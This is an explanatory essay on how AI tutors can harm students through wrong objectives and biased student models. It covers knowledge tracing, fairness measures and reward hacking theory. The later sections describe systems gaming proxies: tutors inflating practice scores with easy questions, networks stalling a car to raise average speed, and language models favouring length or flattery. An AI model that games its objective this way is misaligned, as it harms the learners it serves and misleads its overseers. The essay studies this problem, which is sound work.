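# How an unbiased AI tutor can harm students by optimising the wrong objective

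## How an automated tutor decides, and what counts as bias

An automated tutor is software that chooses what a student does next based on how the student is doing. Psychologists and engineers have built such programs since the 1960s. Older ones drill vocabulary or walk a student through algebra problems step by step, while newer ones, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, use a large language model to hold a conversation. Designers pick a quantity for each tutor to optimise, such as correct answers, minutes of use or skills mastered. But people usually want a tutor to give students knowledge that they keep and can use without help. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the chosen quantity and this purpose that is large enough to change what the tutor does. It can harm every kind of student equally.

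Research on algorithmic fairness looks for a different fault, in which a system treats or serves some people worse than others without good reason. The same tutor can have both faults, and people tend to call both bias. Telling them apart requires some concepts, starting with the parts of a tutor.

### Four ingredients

Richard Atkinson, a Stanford psychologist who was building computer lessons in reading and German vocabulary, set out those parts in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (1972). Before anyone can derive the best way to teach something, Atkinson argued, they have to specify four things:

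1. a model of how the student learns;
2. the instructional actions open to the tutor;
3. the instructional objective;
4. a scale that puts a cost on each action and a payoff on reaching the objective.

Once someone has stated all four precisely, finding a good teaching strategy is a problem in control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines, applied here to a learner.

Computer scientists would now describe the same ingredients as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. Atkinson's German lessons show how the two sets of terms correspond.

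| Atkinson's ingredient | Decision process | In the German lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Model of learning | States and transitions | Each word is in a permanent, temporary or unknown state; practice moves it up, and errors on other words can push a temporary word back to unknown |
| Actions | Actions | Which of the 12 words on the screen to test next |
| Objective | Reward (what earns it) | Correct translations on a test one week later |
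| Costs and payoffs | Reward (how much) | Every word counts the same, and so does every trial |

The result is a policy, the rule the tutor uses to choose its next action from what it knows about the student. Designers can calculate a policy from the ingredients, as Atkinson did, or use reinforcement learning (RL), which finds one by trial and error, keeping whatever produces the most reward.

Atkinson's policy planned only one step ahead. It picked the displayed word most likely to move into the permanent state if the student practised it now. Planning the whole lesson was too much for the computers of the time, and simulations suggested that planning one step ahead came close to the optimum. Students went through 336 trials on 84 words and were tested a week later. Students taught by the policy translated 79% of the words correctly, against 58% for students who had chosen their own words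 and 38% for students who had practised in random order. During the lesson the ranking was reversed, because the policy kept returning to words that students did not yet know. Errors during the lesson did not lower the policy's reward, which counted only the later test.

Atkinson's reading program is the better illustration of how much the objective matters on its own. A school has a fixed number of computer hours to divide among a class of first-graders. Each child's end-of-year reading score rises with time $t$ at the terminal along a curve that flattens out,

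$$P(t) = \alpha - \beta e^{-\gamma t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the child's ceiling, $\alpha - \beta$ the starting level and $\gamma$ the rate of progress. The first hour of use is enough to estimate all three. How should the school divide the hours? Atkinson worked out the answer under four objectives and compared each with an equal split. Aiming for the highest class average raised the predicted mean by 15%, but it also raised the variance by about 15%, since the fast learners pulled far ahead. Aiming for the smallest variance cut the variance by 12% and lowered the mean; aiming for the most children at grade level did much the same, with a cut of 10%. Atkinson preferred a compromise, the highest average obtainable without more spread than the class would have had with no computer at all. That gave a mean 8% higher and a variance 6% lower. These were calculations, and no school had yet tried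 any of the schedules. Still, the children, the data and the model of learning are identical in all four, and only the objective differs.

In most tutoring, the tutor can't observe the student's knowledge directly and has to infer it from their answers. The problem is therefore, more precisely, a partially observable Markov decision process. Designers of language-model tutors still use this framework, but with different rewards. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), the hidden state is the student's mastery of each topic in a network of linked topics, and the observations are the student's replies. The tutor receives a large reward once the student masters the target topic and a small penalty for every step before that. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), the reward is the student's normalised gain between a pre-test and a post-test, and the tutor receives no direct reward for individual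 turns. The student in that paper is another language model with frozen weights, so "learning" means performing better when the conversation is in its context.

### Inferring what a student knows

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is the classic way to infer the hidden state, and *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most widely used. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes the version in Carnegie Mellon University's cognitive tutors, which taught algebra and geometry in about 150 American schools at the time. Corbett and colleagues derived it from a scheme of Atkinson's. BKT assumes that a student has either learned a skill or not, and it uses four probabilities for each skill.

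- Initial knowledge, $P(L_0)$: the student has already learned the skill before the first question.
- Learning, $P(T)$: a student who lacks the skill picks it up at a given practice opportunity.
- Guess, $P(G)$: a student who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway.
- Slip, $P(S)$: a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that initial knowledge is 0.30, learning 0.10, guess 0.20 and slip 0.10, and that a student gets the first question right. That can happen in two ways. The student may have known the skill and avoided a slip, which has probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or may have lacked the skill and guessed, which has probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Bayes' rule takes the share that belongs to real knowledge:

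$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)} = \frac{0.27}{0.27+0.14} \approx 0.66.$$

Then the tutor allows for the chance that working on the question taught the student something:

$$0.66 + (1 - 0.66) \times 0.10 \approx 0.69.$$

So one correct answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.69, while a wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.15. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.92 and then 0.98. The cognitive tutors declare mastery at 0.95, so three correct answers in a row are enough here. The estimate depends heavily on the parameters, though. If the question offers only two options and the real guess rate is 0.50, the same first answer justifies an estimate of 0.49 instead of 0.69.

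The Carnegie Mellon version assumes that students never forget a skill once they have learned it. Pradhan and colleagues allow an optional fifth probability for forgetting. Corbett and colleagues note that tests can validate the tutor's mastery decisions but play no part in making them. BKT has no explicit reward function, but its stopping rule amounts to one, because the tutor treats a skill as mastered when its own estimate that the student has learned it passes 0.95. The estimate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. A tutor rewarded for each skill the student had actually learned might well choose different exercises.

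Many newer systems do the same job with neural networks trained to predict whether a student will get the next question right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write that these deep models have replaced BKT in practice, which is hard to reconcile with Pradhan and colleagues' report that BKT is still common. In either case, the system uses the prediction to decide which skill the student should practise and when to stop.

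### What fairness researchers look for

Research on bias in these systems mostly concerns differences between groups. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, review the evidence using a deliberately narrow definition, under which a model is biased if it performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, trace where bias can enter, from measurement (collecting the data) through model learning to action (whatever the system or a teacher does with a prediction).

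Unrepresentative data are the most familiar source of bias. Baker and Hawn cite a model of college graduation whose sample included more than 14,000 students, only 44 of them indigenous. The model's performance for those 44 was very unstable. Collecting data in the same proportions as the population would not have fixed this, because the group was too small. Baker and Hawn suggest pooling data from several universities or over-sampling the group.

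Labels are harder to deal with. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the people who record it may not treat everyone alike. If a school writes up Black students for behaviour that it overlooks in white students, a model trained on its records of violence reproduces the difference. Baker and Hawn point out that the same records then can't be used to check whether the model works equally well for both groups. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts biases into those of data, algorithms and user interaction, gives the example of automated essay scorers. These tend to mark essays in African American Vernacular English below essays in Standard American English because they learned mostly from the standard variety.

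Bias can also mean that a model predicts less accurately for some groups of students than for others. Dang and colleagues trained four deep knowledge-tracing models on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform. All four predicted less well for students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, two British markers of low income. The gap was about two points of AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks answers that turn out right above those that turn out wrong. The most accurate model had the largest gap. Two standard remedies, reweighting the training data and training the network to hide the student's group, did not help. Gender made almost no difference on Eedi but did on data from the Open University, so an audit of one platform is a poor guide to bias on another.

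Language-model tutors need a different kind of audit, because they can change how they teach as well as what they predict. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) gave five such tutors the same questions and the same simulated student, varying only what the tutor was told about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. They scored teaching behaviours such as spotting mistakes, holding back the answer and breaking the problem into steps. The smallest model was the most consistent, while the four more capable ones all showed wide gaps. Cues about language and immigration had more effect than those about gender or income.

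Researchers also compare outcomes between groups of students. An innovation that helps students on average can close an existing gap, leave it unchanged, or widen it. Kizilcec and Lee report that the gap widens in most studies of educational technology.

### Putting numbers on it

A parity measure is a number that compares groups. Suppose a tutor decides which students in two groups of 100 have mastered a skill, and a careful test, taken without help, then shows which students really have.

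| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who know the skill | 60 | 40 |
| Tutor declares mastery for | 54 of these | 36 of these |
| Students who do not know the skill | 40 | 60 |
| Tutor declares mastery for | 8 of these | 12 of these |

Kizilcec and Lee group the statistical measures under three notions. Independence means that the tutor declares mastery equally often in both groups. This tutor doesn't, since it declares mastery for 62% of group A and 48% of group B. Separation means that the tutor's error rates are the same in both groups, both for students who know the skill and for those who don't. The tutor meets this standard, because in each group it recognises 90% of the students who know the skill and wrongly passes 20% of those who don't. Sufficiency means that a declaration of mastery is equally reliable in both groups. In group A, 54 of the 62 students declared masters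 know the skill (87%), compared with 36 of 48 in group B (75%).

So this tutor satisfies separation and fails the other two, and better engineering would not necessarily help. Baker and Hawn review "impossibility" results showing that some fairness criteria cannot be met together except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal starting rates. Even a large gap can be hard to interpret. On Eedi, Dang and colleagues found that how often the models predicted a correct answer differed by about 11 points between poorer and better-off students. But the poorer students did answer correctly less often, 53% of the time against 60%, so part of the gap was accurate prediction.

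Gains should be compared separately. If group A's average test score rises from 50 to 65 and group B's rises from 40 to 50, both groups have learned, but group A has gained 5 points more, so the gap between their scores has grown from 10 points to 15.

### An unbiased tutor and a wrong objective

Some fairness scholars would count the choice of objective as part of their subject. Kizilcec and Lee warn that the target variable "alone encodes what the algorithm optimizes for". Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, list a "learning bias", which arises when a modelling choice such as the objective function makes a system perform differently on different data. But fairness measures focus more on predictions, as Kizilcec and Lee acknowledge, because right and wrong predictions are easier to quantify than a badly chosen problem. The survey *Trustworthy Intelligent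 Education* (2026) also describes fairness work as mainly finding and reducing bias in learner models and educational decisions, often over a single step or a short period.

A narrower definition of bias keeps it distinct from the fault of optimising the wrong objective. Here, a tutor is unbiased when its data represent the students it teaches, its measurements are equally good for each group, and its predictions have the same error rates across groups (separation). An unbiased tutor may still produce unequal gains, which a fairness researcher would want to know about. The definition places no condition on the tutor's objective.

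Objective misspecification means that the quantity a tutor maximises differs from its intended goal in a way that changes what the tutor does. Model misspecification means that the tutor's assumptions about how students learn are wrong, even if its objective is right. Atkinson's German lessons could have had either problem. The objective would have been wrong if the tutor had maximised correct answers during the lesson, because the purpose was for students to remember the German a week later. If the tutor had instead aimed for high scores on the delayed test but assumed that students never forget a word, its model would have been wrong. Doroudi and Brunskill found in simulations that wrong models can also serve fast and slow learners unequally.

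## Why unbiased data cannot correct a wrong objective

Olukola and Rahimi (2026) write in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* that, even without bias, "an RL tutor may cause harm simply by optimizing the wrong objective". They mention this in passing, as a reason for running their experiments, and don't argue for it. A few lines of algebra can prove the core of the claim.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$, meaning how much knowledge its students keep and can use without help. Some policy $\pi^*$ has the highest true value. Another, $\tilde{\pi}$, scores highest on whatever proxy the designers chose. A tutor trained on $n$ records of student activity ends up with a policy $\pi_n$ that only approximates $\tilde{\pi}$. Its shortfall from the best possible teaching splits into two parts:

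$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_n) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - V(\tilde{\pi})}_{\text{objective gap}} + \underbrace{V(\tilde{\pi}) - V(\pi_n)}_{\text{learning loss}}.$$

The learning loss arises because the tutor learns the proxy's best policy imperfectly. The objective gap depends only on the two objectives and on how students respond to teaching, so it doesn't change with the number of records, $n$.

The learning loss shrinks to zero as representative data accumulate if two conditions hold. First, training must be consistent, meaning that with enough such data the tutor's proxy score approaches the highest possible score. Second, only one policy, $\tilde{\pi}$, can attain that score. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, a small change to a policy makes only a small change to its proxy score and its true value. So as the tutor's proxy score approaches the maximum, its policy approaches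 $\tilde{\pi}$ and its true value approaches $V(\tilde{\pi})$. If two policies tied for the best proxy score, one might teach well and the other badly, and no amount of data on the proxy would determine which one the tutor learned.

The data problems that fairness researchers most often look for, such as unrepresentative samples and groups too small to learn from, contribute to the learning loss. Other data, such as test scores from a month later, might expose the objective gap, but someone would still have to change what the tutor maximises.

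### Two groups, two tutors

Suppose a tutor has 50 turns with each student and can use each turn to give encouragement or set an exercise. Encouragement yields 0.8 units of engagement and no learning. An exercise yields 0.3 units of engagement and raises mastery by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is assumed to measure real knowledge perfectly. Students in groups A and B respond identically. The figures for encouragement and the size of the mastery gain come from a simulation by Olukola and Rahimi, who call zero learning from encouragement a worst case, since well-timed encouragement can keep a struggling student going. The rest of the example is invented.

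A tutor that maximises engagement will encourage every student 50 times. Each student produces 40 units of engagement and learns nothing. Fifty exercises would have produced only 15 units of engagement but raised mastery by 0.5, so the objective gap is 0.5.

Better data would make this tutor worse for students. Early on, with a few noisy records, it might overestimate how engaging exercises are and set 10 of them, and students would gain 0.1. With more data it would stop making this mistake, and students would gain nothing. The learning loss would therefore be negative, because the mistake produced the only teaching students received.

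Every parity measure is zero. Both groups get the same actions, show the same engagement and make the same gain, and the tutor predicts their responses equally well. A tutor that set only exercises would also show no gaps, so parity measures don't distinguish the two tutors.

Now let group B gain only 0.005 per exercise. Under the exercise tutor, A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.25, a gap of 0.25. Under the encouragement tutor, both groups still gain nothing, so the gap is zero. Anyone choosing by the gap alone would pick the encouragement tutor, although both groups gain more with the exercise tutor.

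The gap of 0.25 is still worth knowing about. A school could close it by giving each student in group B 100 exercises, which would raise B to 0.5, or by replacing half of group A's exercises with encouragement, which would lower A to 0.25.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The levelling-down objection is that a person who valued only equality would have to count this as an improvement. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to the fairness measures that computer scientists use. Most of these measures require groups to be equal without specifying at what level. For example, a system can satisfy independence, also called demographic parity, by giving a favourable decision to everyone, to no one, or to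 any equal fraction of each group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' main illustration is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Doctors can have it flag more of the doubtful cases among Black patients, but this also produces more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms to accept, the only way left to close the gap is to flag fewer white patients, so that more of their cancers are missed too and no Black patient is any better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory example of FairLearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, and found that it reached parity partly by lowering results for the better-performing group. People usually report only the gap, which doesn't show whether one group's results improved or the other's got worse.

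*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves that tightening a parity constraint on a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, can even leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions.

The natural reply is that nobody should use a parity measure on its own. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as diagnostic tools, and they note that most egalitarian philosophers are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality. They propose that designers set a minimum acceptable rate for every group, which raises the worse-off group instead of lowering the other. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) goes further and defines group fairness in terms of welfare. In its framework, the user states how much each possible decision helps or harms the person it affects, then chooses a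 rule for distributing that benefit. The rule can be to equalise the benefit across groups, maximise the benefit of the worst-off group (maximin), give that group extra weight, or guarantee every group a minimum. Combining equality with a baseline for each group rules out levelling down.

One example is a cancer drug whose side effects are more common in a minority group. Equal treatment rates would mean giving the drug to minority patients for whom it can be expected to do more harm than good, because the parity measure counts treatment as a benefit for everyone.

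If the benefit is learning, maximin selects the exercise tutor, since the worse-off group gains 0.25 instead of nothing. But maximin selects encouragement, by 40 units to 15, if the benefit is measured as engagement. So the reply answers the objection as long as whoever applies the fairness criterion has already correctly decided what the tutor is for.

### Three ways to get an objective wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort wrong objectives by whether they have the wrong weights, the wrong concept or too narrow a scope. In their running example of traffic, someone who wants short commutes and low emissions might put too little weight on hard acceleration, which burns fuel. They might use average speed as a stand-in for commuting time. Or they might monitor only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

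Designers can easily choose the wrong weights for a tutor's reward, because engagement and mastery have no natural exchange rate. Suppose the tutor above is rewarded for both. For group A, an exercise yields 0.5 less engagement than encouragement and 0.01 more mastery, so the tutor will choose exercises only if a unit of mastery counts for more than 50 units of engagement. Equal weights, which sound balanced, would make it give only encouragement. For the slower group B, the threshold is 100. At a weight of 75, a tutor that has learned exactly how each group responds will give group A only exercises and group B only encouragement. Group A gains 0.5 in mastery and group B gains none, even though the data are accurate for both groups and the same reward applies to every student.

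An AI tutor has the wrong objective if it counts correct answers during practice as learning. It can raise its score by giving generous hints or asking questions the student can already answer.

A tutor with too narrow a scope might reward unaided recall, which is much closer to the intended goal, but check it only at the end of each lesson. Drilling one word many times in a single sitting would then score well, even if the student forgot the word within days. Atkinson avoided this in his German lessons by counting only the test a week later.

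Pan and colleagues tested nine wrong objectives in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Training on five of them led to low reward under the true objective. The five were one of the four objectives with wrong weightings, three of the four that used the wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope. These are too few cases to rank the three types of error.

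How capable the system was mattered a great deal. In one simulation, a program controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the car into traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to brake for it. The average commute also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never got anywhere. In four of the five failures, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The algebra gives a reason to expect such failures, since a system that is better at maximising the proxy gets closer to $\tilde{\pi}$. If $\tilde{\pi}$ is a bad policy, a less capable system may do less damage.

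### Goodhart's law and the theory of reward hacking

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities. They count levelling down as another instance. A gap between groups stops being a useful warning once people use it to choose systems.

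*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pattern in training language models. Early in training, higher rewards go with better answers. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data the reward was based on, where the score depends mostly on surface features such as length or an agreeable tone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of this, in which the reward is a weighted average of true quality and an irrelevant feature. In an example in its appendix, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

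Economists described a version of this problem in human employees much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the measured tasks earn a bonus, the worker loses income by spending time on the others and so shifts effort away from them. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore drills the tested skills and neglects curiosity and good writing. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of output are available.

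*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem with a robot in place of the worker. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them, and all $L$ draw on a limited resource. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still do better on its objective by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resource on an included one.

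For a tutor, the resource might be lesson time. Suppose practice accuracy, engagement, retention and independence each start at 5, none can fall below 0, and people value their sum, which starts at 20. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example about recommending content, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. A tutor that maximises only accuracy and engagement will raise each to about 7.1 and let retention and independence fall to 0. Its proxy score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

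A further theorem gives the condition under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually drives total value below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is, roughly, that total value can't stay up while any attribute grows or shrinks without limit. A student's knowledge can't fall below zero, so the damage a tutor can do has a limit that the theorem doesn't assume. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people revise the objective at regular intervals, which they show can leave people better off in their model.

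When is a proxy safe to optimise, then? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and makes things worse.

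Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic outscores cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores only 0.5. Cleaning only the attic scores higher, at 1, even though it is worth only 1 to the owner.

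Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. A constant reward is the counterpart of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a program with a constant reward has nothing to learn from. If the list of policies is finite, though, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

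A weaker standard may be more practical. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, such as the way a school teaches now. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy produces, and they call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy. Engagement might meet that requirement in ordinary lessons, if attentive students tend to learn more. But ordinary lessons don't consist of 50 rounds of encouragement, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never produces. More data from ordinary lessons would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but no information about those 50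 rounds.

Liu and colleagues therefore train a policy against the worst true reward that the correlation permits. For policies that do only things the reference policy sometimes does, they prove that the improvement in true reward is at least

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $g$ is the gain on the proxy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Rewards are in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the formula guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.2 when the departure is 2. When the departure is 5, the lower bound is −0.4, so students could end up worse off than before. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case performance than an earlier one by Laidlaw and colleagues that also penalises departures from the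 reference policy.

### Wrong objectives and unequal groups

The two-group example covers all four combinations of a right or wrong objective and equal or unequal service. The figures are gains in mastery over 50 turns.

| | Groups served equally | Groups served unequally |
|---|---|---|
| **Right objective** | Rewards learning; both groups learn at the same rate. A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.5. | Rewards learning; B learns half as fast. A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.25. A parity measure shows the gap, and extra exercises for B would close it. |
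| **Wrong objective** | Rewards engagement. A gains 0 and B gains 0. Every parity measure reads zero, and only a new objective would help. | Counts mastery 75 times as much as engagement; B learns half as fast. A gains 0.5 and B gains 0. A parity measure shows the gap, but encouragement for everyone would also close it. A weight above 100 would give both groups exercises. |

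## Mastery estimates and writing feedback that treat groups of students differently

A tutor can optimise the right objective and still teach one group worse than another. If it overestimates what one group knows, for example, it moves those students on from a skill too early. Comparing groups is the right way to find this fault, though the result depends heavily on what is compared.

When Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced BKT in 1994, they noticed that using one set of parameters for everyone made the model overestimate how much weaker students knew and underestimate how much stronger students knew. The weaker students got too little practice and did worse on the test than the model predicted, while the stronger students worked through exercises they didn't need.

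### One model for fast and slow learners

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) measured how unequal the results can be. They used simulated students because in a simulation researchers know exactly who has learned the skill. They call an outcome equitable if different groups reach the same level of knowledge, even if one group takes longer.

The simulated students learn as BKT assumes. None knows the skill at the start, and all have a 20% chance of guessing correctly and a 20% chance of slipping, so they differ only in learning rate. A slow learner has a 0.05 chance of picking up the skill at each exercise and a fast learner has a 0.3 chance. Slow learners therefore need 20 exercises on average, and fast learners need between three and four.

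Doroudi and Brunskill fitted a single BKT model to 200 students drawn from both groups, and its learning rate of 0.096 fell between the two groups' rates. They then had 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners practise until the shared model's estimated probability that they knew the skill reached 95%. They repeated this with the correct model for each group, and with simple rules that count a skill as mastered after a run of correct answers.

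| Rule for declaring mastery | Slow learners passed without the skill | Fast learners passed without the skill | Unneeded exercises (slow / fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for both groups | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

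The shared model passes slow learners too easily because it raises their mastery estimate too much after each exercise. When a student gets the first four exercises right, the model estimates a 0.97 chance that the student knows the skill, which counts as mastery. With the slow learners' true parameters, the estimate would be only 0.84, and the student would get another exercise.

Using the correct models cuts the gap from 5.2 percentage points to 1, and Doroudi and Brunskill consider the remaining gap unsystematic. Part of the improvement comes from passing more fast learners who lack the skill, 2.0% instead of 0.3%. But fast learners also do about two fewer unneeded exercises each, so the change isn't simply levelling down. A 95% threshold allows up to 5% of students to pass by mistake, and the shared model had been stricter than that with fast learners.

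The three-in-a-row rule, which the online maths platform ASSISTments has used, contains no explicit model of learning. It applies the same standard to every student, yet its gap between groups is the largest in the table. Requiring five in a row nearly eliminates mistaken passes in both groups, but gives each student about ten unneeded exercises. It is hard to know in advance how long the run should be. Khan Academy found that even after ten correct answers in a row, students who had taken longer to get there were more likely to miss the next question.

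All of this is far better than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A tutor that gave every student the same number of exercises would have to assign about 46 unnecessary exercises per student to get the gap as low as the shared model does.

A real tutor doesn't know at the start which students learn slowly. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) proposes "Bayesian-Bayesian" knowledge tracing, which initially gives both learning rates equal probability for each student and updates those probabilities after every answer. The paper's standard of equity is stricter than Doroudi and Brunskill's because it requires a tutor to teach every skill to every student in the fewest possible exercises.

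With only one skill to teach, the new model hardly helped, because there was too little time to estimate the student's learning rate. With 20 skills, slow and fast learners both acquired about 96.7% of them, whereas under the shared model slow learners acquired 94.5% and fast learners 99.7%. Slow learners did 493 exercises instead of 467, and fast learners did 120 instead of 170. The new model also worked fairly well for students whose learning rate, 0.18, was not one of the two built into it.

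So a better student model repairs this kind of harm, but it wouldn't correct a wrong objective, because a tutor can use accurate knowledge of its students for any purpose. A tutor that maximised engagement would use it to work out how much encouragement keeps each student on the app.

### A model of the wrong kind

In a second experiment, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improve gradually, instead of all at once as BKT assumes. The probability that such a student answers exercise $i$ correctly is

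$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\gamma i)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the student's starting ability, which averages −2, and $\gamma$ is the gain from each exercise, 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. This is a simple version of the additive factor model, which researchers mostly use to study learning curves. A student of average ability starts with a 12% chance of a correct answer. Reaching 95% takes about 99 exercises for a slow learner and 49 for a fast one.

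Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to these students anyway. BKT has no half-learned state, so it counts mistakes by students who have half-learned a skill as slips, meaning wrong answers from students who know the skill. The fitted slip rate was above 40%. When the model declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance.

Fitting a separate BKT model to each group had worked in the first experiment, but here it left the gap at 11 points and lowered both figures, to 45% and 56%. Requiring five correct answers in a row did better, at 67% and 76%. Only a tutor that used the additive factor model itself brought both groups to about 96%.

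Comparing the groups would reveal the 11-point gap but miss most of the harm. Even the fast learners, who come out ahead, are 35 points short of 95% when the shared model marks them as finished. A wrong student model can therefore hurt everyone, as a wrong objective can, but it can be fixed without changing the tutor's objective.

Doroudi and Brunskill also tried the additive factor tutor on the all-or-nothing students from the first experiment. Almost all of them learned the skill, but slow learners did 19 unneeded exercises on average and fast learners did 10. Erring on the side of more practice protects students from a wrong model, but the extra work falls mostly on slow learners.

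### Equal accuracy and unequal teaching

Auditors usually check how well a tutor predicts answers, because they can do that from its records. Tschiatschek and colleagues show that this check can miss large differences in learning. They simulated two groups, one of which learned more slowly and guessed correctly more often, and built a BKT model that predicted answers almost equally well for both (AUCs of 0.672 and 0.673). When a tutor used this model to teach 20 skills, the slower group learned 29% of them and the faster group 75%.

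The model's parameters explain why. It assumes a 65% chance of learning at every exercise and very little guessing. Under BKT's update rule, any correct answer after the first exercise is enough for the model to count the skill as mastered. Six wrong answers in a row are also enough, because the model assumes that so much practice must have taught the skill. AUC doesn't reveal this, since it measures only how well the model ranks answers.

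The correct models for the two groups looked less fair, with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.671, yet both groups learned about 96% of the skills. The slower group needed 308 exercises and the faster group 105. Tschiatschek and colleagues chose the bad model to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how often it occurs in real tutors. An auditor who compared mastery decisions with what students had learned would have caught the problem at once.

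Data from a real tutor show a milder version. MATHia, made by Carnegie Learning, teaches maths to more than 500,000 students in American middle and high schools and decides mastery with BKT. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues fitted BKT models to two school years of MATHia data, covering 8,549 students and 50 common skills. They compared "emerging readers", the quarter of students with the lowest estimated reading ability, with everyone else. Another model had inferred reading ability from students' behaviour in MATHia's introductory lesson.

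On average, the prediction errors were about the same size in both groups, but in the 2021–22 data the model slightly overestimated emerging readers and slightly underestimated other students. It predicted that emerging readers would get 70.8% of first answers right, and they got 68.7%. For other students it predicted 75.2%, and they got 77.6%. Corbett and Anderson had found the same pattern with weaker and stronger students.

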